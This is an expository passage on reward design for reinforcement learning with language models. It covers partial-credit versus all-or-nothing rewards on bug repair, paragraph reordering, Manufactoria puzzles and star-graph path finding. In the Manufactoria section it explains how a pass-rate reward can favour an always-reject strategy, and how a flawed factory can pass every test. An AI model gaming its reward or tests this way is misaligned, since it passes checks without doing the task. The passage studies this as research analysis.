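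One example shows that this can happen, but not how often it does or where the threshold lies on other tasks. Both experiments also tested the model on the target it had trained on, so it could do well by memorising a route to 117 without getting better at algebra. In an ordinary training run with thousands of problems, the model sees each one only a few times, so it has much less opportunity to build on a rare success.

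### When the target is only one of many right answers

Closeness to the target is a less reliable reward when other answers would also be correct. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to repair bugs reported on GitHub. A correctly formatted repair received a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how closely its text resembled the developers' own repair. When the researchers rewarded only exact matches, the average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the model ended up worse at repairing bugs.

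But a bug can have many good repairs, so matching the developers' version exactly is not the true objective here. A repair that works but looks different from theirs may earn little, while a broken one that gets a single crucial character wrong may earn almost 1. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring equally good alternatives.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA, tests whether low similarity scores are useful. Setting every text-similarity score below 0.5 to zero raised the share of bugs that a 14-billion-parameter model fixed from 42.6% to 42.8% in one setting and from 41.2% to 41.6% in another. The cut-off brought no such gain when another language model judged similarity of meaning instead of text. *Nemotron-Cascade* concludes that low scores give unreliable guidance, though the gains are too small to be much evidence.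 If that is right, similarity rewards may work poorly as a warm-up, because a model in the all-zero region will mostly produce attempts with low scores.

### Putting paragraphs back in order

A task can also have one right answer without anyone having to write it. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two, four, six or eight paragraphs from long documents and trained models to put them back in the right places. A complete reconstruction earned 1. An answer that used every removed paragraph exactly once but in the wrong order earned the fraction of those paragraphs in the right place. Any other answer earned 0.

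Xiao and colleagues compared this partial-credit reward with a reward for complete reconstructions only, using the same reward throughout each training run. They tested the trained models on RULER, a set of artificial tasks that require finding and combining information in long texts. The two rewards gave similar results for LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the all-or-nothing reward was clearly worse for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M. They suspect that rare rewards made training unstable. In the Qwen run with partial credit, the partial score on held-out documents rose earlier and more steadily than the share of complete reconstructions.

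The similar results for LLaMA are less surprising because training began with documents missing two paragraphs and worked up to eight. With two paragraphs, the partial-credit and all-or-nothing rewards are identical, since a model that gets one right must get both right. Random guessing also succeeds half the time, compared with one time in 24 for four paragraphs and one in 40,320 for eight. The easy documents therefore served as a warm-up, because a model trained on the all-or-nothing reward could start on problems it sometimes solved and apply what it learned to harder ones.

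Partial credit also measured closeness to the right order less accurately than edit distance would have. If the right order is A, B, C, D and the model answers B, C, D, A, every paragraph is in the wrong place and the reward is 0, even though B, C and D are in the right sequence. With edit distance, the reward would be 0.5, because the answer can be corrected in two edits, deleting the final A and inserting it at the front.

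## Manufactoria puzzles: about 100 steps of partial credit, then all or nothing

The runs on the film line, the AIME problem and the shuffled documents each used one reward throughout. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026) switched rewards during training. They took a small language model that had never solved a certain kind of programming puzzle, rewarded it for each test passed for about 100 steps, and then rewarded it only for passing every test. The full-pass rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps and then jumped to nearly 100%. Neither reward alone produced this jump.

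The work also appeared on the programme of the NeurIPS conference as *DELTA*, which is the name of the benchmark it introduced.

### Factories that sort coloured tapes

Manufactoria is a 2010 Flash game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of red, blue, yellow or green marks (R, B, Y or G), and the factory has to accept some tapes and reject the rest. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language, so a model can write a factory as text and a checker can run tapes through it.

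The language has two kinds of working parts. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot to a different part depending on that colour. A painter adds a colour to the back of the tape. The factory accepts a robot by sending it to the end point. Any robot that never gets there counts as rejected, including one that loops forever.

The language has no variables and no ordinary program structure. In a blog post, Sun and colleagues compare it to a Turing machine that can read only at the left end of its tape and write only at the right. They wanted puzzles where knowing normal code would help little, and they report that even GPT-5 scored 0% on some of them in 2025.

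The benchmark has fourteen families of these puzzles. In the HAS family, the factory must accept tapes that contain a given pattern. The pattern can be a run of consecutive colours, a series of colours in order with gaps allowed, or a minimum number of certain colours.

One published HAS puzzle asks for a factory that accepts any tape with RYRY in a row. The factory has no memory except the robot's position, so each position has to stand for how much of the pattern the robot has just shown:

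| Matched so far | Next colour R | Next colour Y | Next colour B or G |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | R | nothing | nothing |
| R | R | RY | nothing |
| RY | RYR | nothing | nothing |
| RYR | R | accept | nothing |

The entries after a mismatch are the easiest to get wrong. If the robot has shown R, Y, R and the next colour is another R, the match has failed. But that last R could start a new match, so the factory must go back to "R" rather than "nothing". Each puller handles only two colours, either red and blue or yellow and green, so every row of the table takes two pullers.

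The checker tries 30 tapes on this puzzle. Eight contain the pattern and 22 don't, which makes partial credit surprisingly generous:

| What the factory does | Tests passed | Pass-rate reward | Full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every tape | 8 of 30 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Rejects every tape | 22 of 30 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Accepts only tapes that begin with RYRY | 26 of 30 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Looks for RYRY anywhere | 30 of 30 | 1 | 1 |

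A factory can earn the full-pass reward and still be wrong if the tests miss its error. For example, one that starts again from "nothing" after every mismatch passes all 30 tests, although it would wrongly reject the tape RRYRY.

### Three ways to reward the same model

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 742 HAS puzzles and tested it on another 100. Before training, the model had no success in 128 samples, even though the benchmark classes this puzzle family as easy.

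They trained it with GRPO. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts in all.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Full-pass reward throughout | Stalled |
| Pass-rate reward throughout | Stopped improving after about 100 steps, with a full-pass rate under 0.01% |
| Pass-rate reward for about 100 steps, then full-pass reward | Full-pass rate under 1% for about 450 steps, then a jump to nearly 100% |

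The stall under the full-pass reward is expected in the all-zero region. The other two results are harder to explain. When partial credit stopped working, fewer than one attempt in 10,000 passed every test, so it seems to have achieved almost nothing by then. Yet the full-pass reward, which had been useless on the original model, worked on the model trained with partial credit.

### Why partial credit stopped helping

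A likely reason training settled at near misses here is that the model found a safe way to pass most of the tests. With the film line, a penalty for drifting from the starting model could explain the near misses, but Sun and colleagues set that penalty to zero.

In a made-up example, a model that always answers "reject" passes 80% of the tests. A model that tries to find the pattern solves the puzzle in 10% of attempts and passes 30% of the tests in the rest, because the factory often breaks. Its average pass rate is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. The pass-rate reward is therefore more than twice as high for always answering "reject", even though that can never solve the puzzle.

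GRPO would act on that preference even in a group that contains a full solution. Suppose ten of the sixteen attempts always reject, and six look for the pattern, of which one succeeds:

| Attempt | Number in group | Advantage under pass-rate reward | Advantage under full-pass reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rejects | 10 | 0.59 | −0.26 |
| Looks for the pattern and fails | 5 | −1.45 | −0.26 |
| Looks for the pattern and succeeds | 1 | 1.40 | 3.87 |

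The six attempts that look for the pattern have a combined advantage of −5.9 under the pass-rate reward and +2.6 under the full-pass reward. Training with the pass-rate reward therefore discourages the approach as a whole, though it reinforces the one success. If these attempts have enough in common, switching to the full-pass reward makes training encourage the approach instead.

The 80% figure is plausible. Always rejecting passes 73% of the tests on the RYRY puzzle. On two other published HAS puzzles, one with gaps allowed and one that counts colours, it passes 16 of 28 tests (57%) and 15 of 22 (68%). Once nearly every attempt in a group always rejects, the rewards are nearly all the same, so the pass-rate reward provides little further training signal.

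The model may have settled on something more sophisticated. A factory that accepts only tapes beginning with the pattern would earn still more on the RYRY puzzle, and it is much closer to a solution because only its connections after a mismatch need to change. If the model's attempts were like this, they would also look saturated, but they would be a good starting point for the second phase. The switch succeeded, which suggests that the warm-up left at least some attempts of this kind.

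### How one success in 10,000 attempts can be enough

With 768 attempts per step, a full-pass rate of 0.01% produces 0.077 successes per step on average, or one about every 13 steps. Under the full-pass reward, the whole update in a step with one success comes from the group containing it, whereas under the pass-rate reward that program's effect would have been diluted by updates from dozens of groups of partly correct programs.

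At a rate of 0.5%, there are about four successes per step, and almost every update contains some useful information.

The long wait followed by a jump fits a simple model in which each success raises the full-pass rate by the same percentage. Each doubling of the rate then needs the same number of successes, but they arrive twice as fast as during the previous doubling, so it takes half as many steps. Seven doublings take the rate from 0.01% to 1.28%. If they take 450 steps in total, the first takes about 227 steps and the last fewer than four. On a graph of the full-pass rate, nearly all of those steps look like a flat line at zero, even though the rate is rising the whole time.

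The model leaves out a lot, including luck and the differences between puzzles. It also assumes that success on one puzzle helps with others. This must be true to some extent. With 742 puzzles and 48 per step, each puzzle comes up only about once every 15 steps, so rare successes could not build on each other this fast if each pattern had to be learned separately. Learning carries over easily between HAS puzzles because the method for finding RYRY also finds any other run of colours once the connections are changed to match.

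If this is roughly right, a slightly lower starting rate makes the wait much longer. A warm-up that ended at 0.005% would need one more doubling at the beginning, which alone would take about 450 steps. At 0.001%, the wait would be around 4,500 steps. Sun and colleagues' runs took about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 H100 graphics processors, so results would stay flat for about two weeks. The stalled run on the full-pass reward could in principle have been a very slow start instead of a permanent failure, though the difference might not matter to a developer paying for the processors.

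### What "grokking" means here

Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a word that usually describes a different effect in supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with known answers. A small network can first memorise its training examples while still failing on new ones, then much later start to get the new ones right quite suddenly. This is puzzling because the network keeps learning something general after it has apparently finished.

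There was no such gap on the HAS puzzles. The model did badly even on its training puzzles throughout the plateau, so it had not memorised solutions before learning to generalise. Sun and colleagues use "grokking" to mean a long phase of exploration with almost no reward, then an abrupt rise in the full-pass rate, then convergence near the top. The two kinds of grokking produce similar graphs, but an explanation of one need not apply to the other.

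They found the same plateau and jump in other runs. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, had both on the HAS puzzles. So did Qwen3-4B-Instruct on REGEX puzzles, where the factory has to accept tapes that match a pattern, such as one or more copies of RBR followed by an optional B.

BouncingSim, another part of the benchmark, is the most informative comparison because it needed no warm-up. The model has to write a program that predicts where a ball will be after bouncing inside a polygon for a given time. Both the ball and the polygon can be irregular, rotating or moving, and the model earns the full-pass reward only if the program gets the position right at every time tested. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 of the simplest problems, 1,000 from each of six families. The model could already solve a few, so they used the full-pass reward from the start.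 The full-pass rate stayed near zero until around step 200 and then jumped to about 70%.

The jump comes from learning with a reward that becomes more frequent as the model improves, not from the warm-up. The original Qwen2-7B also had a plateau and a jump on the film line without any partial credit. On the HAS puzzles, the warm-up seems to have shortened the plateau enough for the researchers to see the jump.

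Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed theory of plateaus in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They analyse a task in which a model must apply L operations in the right order and is rewarded only if the final result is correct. Their model is a very simple transformer that already performs each operation perfectly and only has to learn to combine them. They prove that the model can learn short sequences through training, but that beyond a certain length the initial updates are exponentially small.

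A mixture of lengths can overcome this. Once the model has learned the shorter sequences, it sometimes succeeds on slightly longer ones, which then become the source of useful updates. If the next length in the mixture is much longer, the reward stays flat for a long time before it jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained models to multiply numbers. Training on a full range of digit counts gave steady progress from easy to hard problems, while a mixture with large gaps left the harder problems at zero for long periods, sometimes until the end of training.

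Huang and colleagues cite the Manufactoria runs as an example of this kind of jump. Their theory may well apply, since some HAS patterns are longer than others and a model could learn the short ones first. But it isn't needed to explain the HAS curve, because simple doubling would produce a plateau even if every puzzle were equally hard. Breaking down the full-pass rate by pattern length would help distinguish the two explanations. If Huang and colleagues are right, the model should start solving puzzles with short patterns well before the rest.

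### Attempts to shorten the wait

Once their recipe worked, Sun and colleagues tried to make the jump come sooner. One method was experience replay: they saved every successful attempt, and when a puzzle came up again, they added up to three of its most recent successes to the new group of attempts. After the model had solved a puzzle once, that puzzle would no longer produce a group of only failures, at least while the saved attempts stayed in use.

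With replay, the jump came earlier, but the model then took longer to converge than it did without replay. Sun and colleagues think this is because earlier versions of the model wrote the saved attempts. GRPO works best on attempts that the current model would write, and an old solution may use an approach the model no longer uses. Replay also can't help before the first success, since there is nothing to save yet.

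They then combined replay with feedback from the checker. When the model finished an incorrect answer, they inserted the tests it had failed and let it continue writing, once per attempt. This also made the jump happen earlier, but training became less stable. The model often kept its original solution despite the feedback. Because this run used both methods, it doesn't show how much feedback would have helped without replay.

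The warm-up had a clearer benefit on the REGEX puzzles. The untrained model occasionally solved these, so training on the full-pass reward alone worked from the start, but slowly and with occasional setbacks. After a 100-step warm-up on the pass-rate reward, training on the full-pass reward was faster and steadier. This suggests that a warm-up can be worthwhile even for a model that already solves some of the puzzles. However, the comparison rests on one training curve for each method, and the setbacks could differ in another run.

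In another REGEX run, the model went through its plateau and jump and converged, but its performance eventually collapsed when Sun and colleagues kept training. They recommend stopping early or finding a way to stabilise training once the solutions have settled. The cause is unclear. The lack of a drift penalty may have contributed, because nothing kept the model near the version that worked. A model that solves almost every puzzle also gets very few useful updates, so the remaining ones, perhaps from faulty or unusual puzzles, have more influence.

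The warm-up did not work on every family. On the harder PREPEND puzzles, partial credit never got the full-pass rate off zero.

### How much depends on one run?

No experiment varied the length of the warm-up. Sun and colleagues used about 100 steps, around when the pass-rate reward stopped helping on the HAS puzzles, but 50 might have been enough. A longer warm-up could have done harm by further reinforcing a safe approach, such as always rejecting. It's also unclear whether an abrupt switch is better than the gradual fade that worked for the simulated wrestlers.

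There are also no repeated runs with different random seeds. The seed affects which attempts the model samples, which matters a great deal when successes are rare. If the full-pass rate is 0.01% after the switch, the first success takes 13 steps on average, but in one run in ten it would take more than 30. An unlucky start also delays all the learning that builds on early successes. The published delay of about 450 steps could easily have been 250 or 800 with another seed.

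*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports that three dramatic findings from single runs of a tiny network, with about 12,000 parameters, were caused by the choice of random seed. Ootani concludes that evidence for grokking should be the share of runs in which it happens, not one good example.

The Manufactoria result is probably less fragile than this in one respect. The difference between nearly 0% and nearly 100% is very large, and plateaus followed by jumps appeared with two models and several kinds of problem, so the two-phase recipe probably didn't work on the HAS puzzles purely by luck. How often the recipe works and how long it takes are much less certain.

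### Did the model learn something new?

Sun and colleagues designed the benchmark to test the common view that reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among things it can already do. The main evidence for this view is that training often raises the success rate on a single attempt without raising pass@k for large k, such as 128. The trained model succeeds more reliably, but on problems the original model would have solved with enough attempts.

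The HAS puzzles look like a counterexample, because the original model failed on all 128 attempts and the trained model almost always succeeded. Sun and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can discover something new if the training is done well.

But failing 128 times in a row doesn't show that a model can never solve a puzzle. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 53% chance of doing so. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is roughly 3/n, or 2.3% for 128 samples.

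Pooling the puzzles gives a tighter bound on the original success rate. If the model had failed 128 times on each of the 100 test puzzles, the 12,800 failures would put its average success rate below about 0.023%. But a rate of 0.023% would still produce one success every five or six training steps, and it is higher than the 0.01% rate after the warm-up. The stalled run on the full-pass reward is better evidence that the original rate was even lower. Every 100 steps of that run added 76,800 attempts, so 100 steps without a success would imply a rate below 0.004%.

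More sampling could lower the limit further, but never to zero. A language model gives some probability to every possible text, including a correct factory. Whether training "created" a solution or "amplified" one therefore depends partly on how small a probability can be and still count as an ability. An ability that would take 25,000 attempts to observe is of little practical use, and making it reliable is an achievement under either description.

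Sun and colleagues published the model's answers, before and after training, to a puzzle that asks for a machine that accepts tapes containing the consecutive symbols BRRR. Before training, the model already had the right general idea, a machine whose states record how much of the pattern has appeared. But its design rejected the robot at the first mismatch, so it could only accept tapes that begin with BRRR. The model also left out the keyword that marks each part as a puller, so the code broke the language's syntax rules.

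After training, the model wrote eight correctly labelled pullers, two for each state. A stray B sent the robot back to the state for "one colour matched", and a yellow or green mark sent it back to the start. When the tape ran out, the robot looped forever, which the rules count as a rejection.

This is only one pair of answers, but it suggests that "new algorithm" is too strong a term. Machines that recognise patterns in this way are standard material in computer science courses, and the model had evidently learned about them. Before training, it could not apply the idea in an unfamiliar language without making a mistake. Training fixed that, which took the model from solving none of these puzzles to solving nearly all of them.

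In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues take a position between the two sides, arguing that reinforcement learning does teach new skills by combining old ones. Their experiment controls what the model knows more tightly than Manufactoria does. They invented functions that transform strings of text, gave them meaningless names, and first taught the model what each one does. They then hid the definitions during reinforcement learning, so the model could solve the problems only if it had already learned the functions. The new skill was applying several known functions in sequence.

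The tests on BouncingSim support the same view. After training on the simplest problems, Sun and colleagues tested the model on several kinds of problem it had not seen:

| Test problems | Full-pass rate after training |
|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind and difficulty | 70–85% |
| Same kind, slightly harder | 50–75% |
| Same kind, moderately harder | 15–50% |
| Same kind, much harder | below 10% |
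| Two familiar complications at once | 60–70% |
| Motion of a qualitatively new kind | near 0% |

The most striking gains were on problems that combined features the model had practised only separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves. The model solved almost none of these problems before training and most of them afterwards. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining skills is easier in code than in mathematics, because a program can often handle two complications by joining the code for each.

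In the last row, the ball bounces back and forth in a perfectly repeating pattern that occurs only for special combinations of speed and rotation. Solving these problems takes a different insight from simulating one collision after another, and the model did not gain that insight from training on ordinary collisions. It had learned to write a good simulator and apply it to new situations, but it showed no sign of having become better at recognizing problems that need a different approach.

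## Puzzles and path finding where dense rewards left success at zero

On the HAS puzzles, about 100 steps of partial credit produced just enough successes for training on the full-pass reward to make progress. Sun and colleagues tried the same partial credit on PREPEND, a harder family from their benchmark. The average pass rate rose a little and levelled off, but the full-pass rate stayed at zero.

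*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports a similar failure on a path-finding task, with two dense rewards that work quite differently from a pass rate. The model learned the task once they added easier examples to the training data, without changing the reward.

### Adding to the front of a tape

One PREPEND puzzle requires a factory that puts BR at the beginning of any tape. A Manufactoria factory can only remove marks from the front and add them at the back, so it cannot do this directly. Puzzles about adding marks to the end need only a few painters in a row, and Sun and colleagues class these puzzles as basic.

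If the tape has only red and blue marks, one solution uses a yellow mark as a bookmark. For the tape RB, it works like this:

| Action | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | RB |
| Paint yellow, blue and red at the back | RBYBR |
| Move the front mark to the back | BYBRR |
| Move the front mark to the back | YBRRB |
| Yellow is at the front, so remove it and stop | BRRB |

The factory needs only seven parts, so the hard step is thinking of the bookmark. When Sun and colleagues tested four popular models, only GPT-5 had much success on families at this level of difficulty. The model they trained has 4 billion parameters.

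Partial credit probably gives little guidance toward this solution. A HAS factory only has to accept or reject each tape, so one that always rejects passes more than half the tests on the published puzzles. In PREPEND, the final tape has to be right, so a factory that adds BR at the wrong end passes only when the tape is empty or already consists of repeated BRs.

A factory could score higher if it treated each short tape as a separate case, such as by turning R into BRR. But this takes one puller for tapes of up to one mark, three for up to two marks and seven for up to three, and no number of special cases makes a general method. Sun and colleagues don't show which factories the model wrote, so it may have got stuck in some other way. They attribute the failure to the model's capacity and the difficulty of the puzzles.

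During training, this failure is hard to tell apart from the successful HAS warm-up, which ended with so few successes that its full-pass rate would also look like zero on a graph. A developer deciding whether to switch rewards would do better to count individual successes than to rely on the graph. Sun and colleagues report only the partial-credit phase for PREPEND, but switching to the full-pass reward would have given the model nothing to learn from, because it had no successes.

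### Finding a path through a star graph

Prakash and Buvanesh used star graphs, which have a central node and several arms. The model gets a scrambled list of edges and the numbers of the central node and the node at the end of one arm. It has to write out the path between those two nodes. In a published example with three arms, the path runs from node 4 through node 2 to node 7.

The hard version has ten arms, and each path has ten nodes including the centre, so the model has to find nine edges in a list of ninety. The task needs no outside knowledge and has a simple solution. The model can work backward from the end of the arm, because each node along the way has only one new neighbour.

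Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, never found a correct path on the hard graphs during training. Prakash and Buvanesh first trained it with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and a reward of 1 for the exact path. As expected when all rewards are zero, the model didn't improve.

Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two methods that score individual steps of the model's reasoning. Both failed, even though they ran for about five times as long to make up for their slower iterations. Faulty code is an unlikely explanation, because the model learned the task with the same code on graphs with three arms and three-node paths, where it started at about 20% success.

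### Why the step scores were all zero

VinePPO, the first of these methods, scores a step by sampling continuations. Prakash and Buvanesh had the model finish its answer three times from the point just before the step and three times from the point just after it. If V is the share of correct answers, the step's advantage is

A = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Training makes every token in a step more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table uses made-up counts to show how this could work for one failed attempt.

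| Point in the attempt | Easy graph: correct continuations | Advantage of the step | Hard graph: correct continuations | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 of 3 | | 0 of 3 | |
| Follows a wrong arm to its end | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Goes back and tries the right arm | 3 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Misreads an edge | 0 of 3 | −1 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

On the easy graph, VinePPO distinguishes the good decision from the mistake, even though the attempt received no reward. Dr. GRPO would have treated every step in the attempt alike. This difference may be why VinePPO needed fewer iterations on the three-arm graphs.

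On the hard graph, the model made the same good decision but could not finish the path from there either, so the step earned no reward. The signal is dense only in that the method computes a number for every step.

This can happen even when continuations occasionally succeed. If each one succeeds 1% of the time, all six fail in 94% of cases. When one does succeed, it is as likely to start before a useless step as after it, so the step gets a third of a point of credit or blame by chance.

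VinePPO's advantages over an attempt add up to the final reward minus the value at the start, because the intermediate values cancel, as in potential-based shaping. VinePPO can therefore spread information about success over the steps of an attempt, but that information comes only from successful answers.

Progress Rewards, the second method, uses a helper model to write the continuations. If B is the attempt's ordinary advantage within its group, each step gets the weight

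B + 5 · (V_helper(after the step) − V_helper(before the step))

B is zero when the whole group fails, so only the helper can supply a signal. Prakash and Buvanesh first used the usual helper, the untrained model, and gave it four tries at each continuation. It never succeeded either, so the second term was also zero.

### Helpers that could solve the task

A stronger helper avoids this problem. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two copies of the same small model as helpers, both on easier graphs and one also on hard graphs.

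| Helper's training data | Accuracy on hard graphs | Steps with a non-zero advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Five arms, five-node paths | about 65% | about 50% |
| Equal mixture of those and the hard graphs | about 85% | about 60% |

The model being trained now got a signal on at least half of its steps, but it never learned to solve the hard graphs. Its answers often degenerated, and it repeated the same characters or words until it ran out of space.

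Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too unlike the model they guided. A step can be useful to a helper but not to the model in training, if that model lacks the skill to continue from it. The Progress Rewards paper also warns against helpers that are too strong, because a helper that can recover from any mistake gives good and bad steps the same value.

That may have happened here. If its tries were independent, a helper that is right 65% of the time would succeed at least once in four tries in 98.5% of cases.

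A non-zero advantage may also be noise. Suppose a helper succeeds on 85% of its continuations no matter what the model has written so far. Two sets of three continuations would still contain different numbers of successes 51% of the time, so about half the steps would get credit or blame by chance. Giving the helper four tries per continuation makes these chance differences rarer, but the share of steps with a non-zero advantage is still a poor guide to how many of those advantages were informative.

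A third method, best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, rewards the model for having at least one success among several attempts, which is meant to make its answers more varied. With no successes to reinforce, the method could only make the model's failures less likely. When Prakash and Buvanesh tried it on the five-arm graphs, the model again started repeating characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented this but left the success rate at zero.

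### Partial credit for a path

Prakash and Buvanesh conclude that dense rewards fail when the model never succeeds, but their experiments support this only for rewards estimated from successful continuations. A pass-rate reward doesn't require any successes, because a program that passes three of ten tests earns partial credit even if the model has never written one that passes all ten. The study doesn't test pass-rate rewards, so it doesn't contradict the HAS result.

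A checker for paths could give partial credit too, such as the share of the ten nodes in the right position. An answer that followed the right arm for five nodes and then went wrong would earn at least 0.5. But the question already gives the first and last nodes, so an answer with those two and eight invented ones would earn 0.2, while one that carefully followed a wrong arm would earn 0.1 for the centre alone. The reward might teach the model to copy two numbers from the question first, and it is unclear whether the model would then learn to search.

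### Easier graphs as a way off zero

Training succeeded when half the problems were five-arm graphs with five-node paths. The model could sometimes solve these, so it could learn from the ordinary all-or-nothing reward. After learning them, it began to solve the ten-arm graphs as well.

Training only on five-arm graphs was enough for one helper to solve 65% of the ten-arm graphs, which the original model never solved. At that success rate, all five attempts in a group fail only about 0.5% of the time, so the full-pass reward works well on the ten-arm graphs from then on.

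Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help:

| Easy half of the training data | What the model learned | Hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Five arms, five-node paths | to search several arms | solved |
| Two arms, five-node paths | often to check two arms, then answer | not solved |
| Five arms, two-node paths | to look up a single edge | not solved |

In the two failed runs, the average training reward settled near 0.5 because the model was solving nearly all of the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. Partial success on every problem could produce the same average.

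The two-arm graphs taught a shortcut that works when there are only two arms. With ten arms, checking two would still find the right one a fifth of the time, which would have given the model plenty of successes to learn from, so it presumably also made mistakes following the longer arms. The graphs with two-node paths taught even less, because the answer is just the two nodes named in the question.

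Because all this would have been hard to predict, Prakash and Buvanesh tried an equal mixture of all three easy kinds and the hard graphs, and the model learned every kind, including the hard one. They recommend including every available level of difficulty instead of trying to choose the right one. The shortcuts did no lasting harm, probably because a model that checks only two arms fails on the five-arm graphs often enough to unlearn the habit.

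Prakash and Buvanesh's explanation is that easier problems teach reusable sequences of actions, such as following an arm to its end and then going back to try another. Once the model can do these reliably, it has far fewer possibilities to search than when it chooses every token from scratch. The evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, and they leave open whether the result carries over to mathematics or programming.

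### Two equally easy puzzle families

Manufactoria provides a second test of what makes an easier task useful. As an alternative to partial credit, Sun and colleagues trained their model in three stages. The first stage used 350 basic puzzles, such as accepting tapes that start with BR, and the last used the HAS puzzles. For the middle stage, they compared two puzzle families that are about equally difficult for existing models.

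After a middle stage of 560 REGEX puzzles, whose patterns have optional or repeated parts, the model mastered HAS almost completely. In COMPR puzzles, blue stands for 1 and red for 0, and the model must build a factory that accepts binary numbers above some limit. With 535 of these in the middle stage, the model's success on HAS levelled off at a low rate.

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to REGEX and HAS both being about recognising patterns. A more specific reason may be that both kinds of factory have to send a robot back to an earlier position, HAS after a mismatch and REGEX whenever part of a pattern repeats. A COMPR factory can keep track of the number read so far, which never gets smaller as it reads more digits, so after any leading zeros the robot only moves forward. The model may therefore never have learned from COMPR to send a robot back, the step missing from its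 failed attempt at the BRRR puzzle.

The comparison uses one published run per family, but the gap is large. The comparison also shows that a developer can't judge an easier task by its success rate alone.

### Passing progress from short problems to long ones

The theory of plateaus by Huang and colleagues, in which a model has to apply L operations in the right order, also shows how much problems of each length contribute to training. Let s be, roughly, the model's chance of getting one operation right. The success rate is then close to sᴸ, apart from lucky guesses, and the size of the update from problems of length L is proportional to

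sᴸ · (1 − s)

The first factor is tiny while the model rarely succeeds, and the second shrinks once the model rarely fails. The table shows this calculation for three lengths from an experiment by Huang and colleagues, assuming for simplicity that s is the same at every length.

| Chance of getting one operation right | L = 5 | L = 15 | L = 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
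| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.0009 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.006 |

At s = 0.5, the model learns only from the shortest problems. Training on them raises s for problems of every length, and by s = 0.9 the model also learns from the 15-operation problems. That helps raise s further, until the longest problems become useful. Huang and colleagues call this a relay effect.

If the middle length is missing, training on the shortest problems alone has to raise s almost to 1, and the updates from those problems shrink as s rises. This explains the long plateaus in mixtures with large gaps, although in the theory the model eventually learns even the longest problems.

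The experiment with a tiny transformer matches the theory. When trained on problems of a single length, the transformer learned those with 5 operations but made almost no progress on those with 15 or 45. When trained on a mixture of all three lengths, its progress on shorter problems carried over to longer ones. With a mixture of 5 and 35 operations, performance on the 35-operation problems stayed near zero until the end of training, even though they are shorter than the 45-operation problems in the first mixture.

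They found a similar limit when they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply. Its accuracy rose above 90% within 100 steps when it trained on three-digit or four-digit numbers alone, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained on five-digit numbers alone.

The theory covers only problems that differ in length, which Huang and colleagues name as its main limitation. It doesn't explain why COMPR failed where REGEX worked, since those families differ in the skills they need. It also doesn't fully account for the two-arm graphs, which have the same path length as the useful five-arm graphs but can be solved without learning to search more than two arms.

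### Making the easier tasks

A developer without suitable easier tasks may be able to make some from the hard ones. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems as simpler variants. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1–4% for earlier methods. The comparison is rough because different studies choose their hard problems differently.

TD-Grokking, a method from June 2026, breaks problems on which the model earns no reward into smaller ones during training. It outperformed existing methods on mathematical and medical tasks. A subproblem whose answer a program can check gives the model another chance to earn a full reward, so decomposition works a little like partial credit. But the model attempts each part separately, so it can succeed at a later part even if it would have failed an earlier one. It may still be unable to put the parts together.

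Training from easy to hard can also help with problems that a model almost never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports solving problems on which a model had failed up to 256 times. As with the 128 failures on the HAS puzzles, the model could still have had a small success rate, here up to about 1.2%. It might therefore have learned some of these problems from the full-pass reward alone, but slowly.

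Partial credit requires a checker that scores parts of an answer, and the model must be able to pass more of those parts by moving toward a full solution. Training on easier tasks requires only an all-or-nothing checker, but the model must sometimes solve those tasks, and the method that solves them must also work on the hard task. Sun and colleagues prefer partial credit as the more general remedy because it doesn't require finding a related family of puzzles.

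Partial credit was available for PREPEND but didn't work, and Sun and colleagues don't report trying to lead up to it with easier puzzles. None of their basic or easy families seems to require moving marks from the front of the tape to the back. A new family could teach this directly, first with factories that move a single mark and then with ones that move every mark up to a yellow one. A model that had mastered the second kind would only need to paint three marks first to solve PREPEND.

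## LeetCode and LiveCodeBench: partial credit against an all-tests reward

The ten-arm star graphs and the HAS and PREPEND puzzles began in the all-zero region, where the sparse reward is useless. An ordinary collection of programming problems is more mixed. A model solves some of them from the start, fails others on every attempt, and succeeds on a few of sixteen attempts at the rest. The full-pass reward therefore already works on much of the collection, and partial credit has to improve on it.

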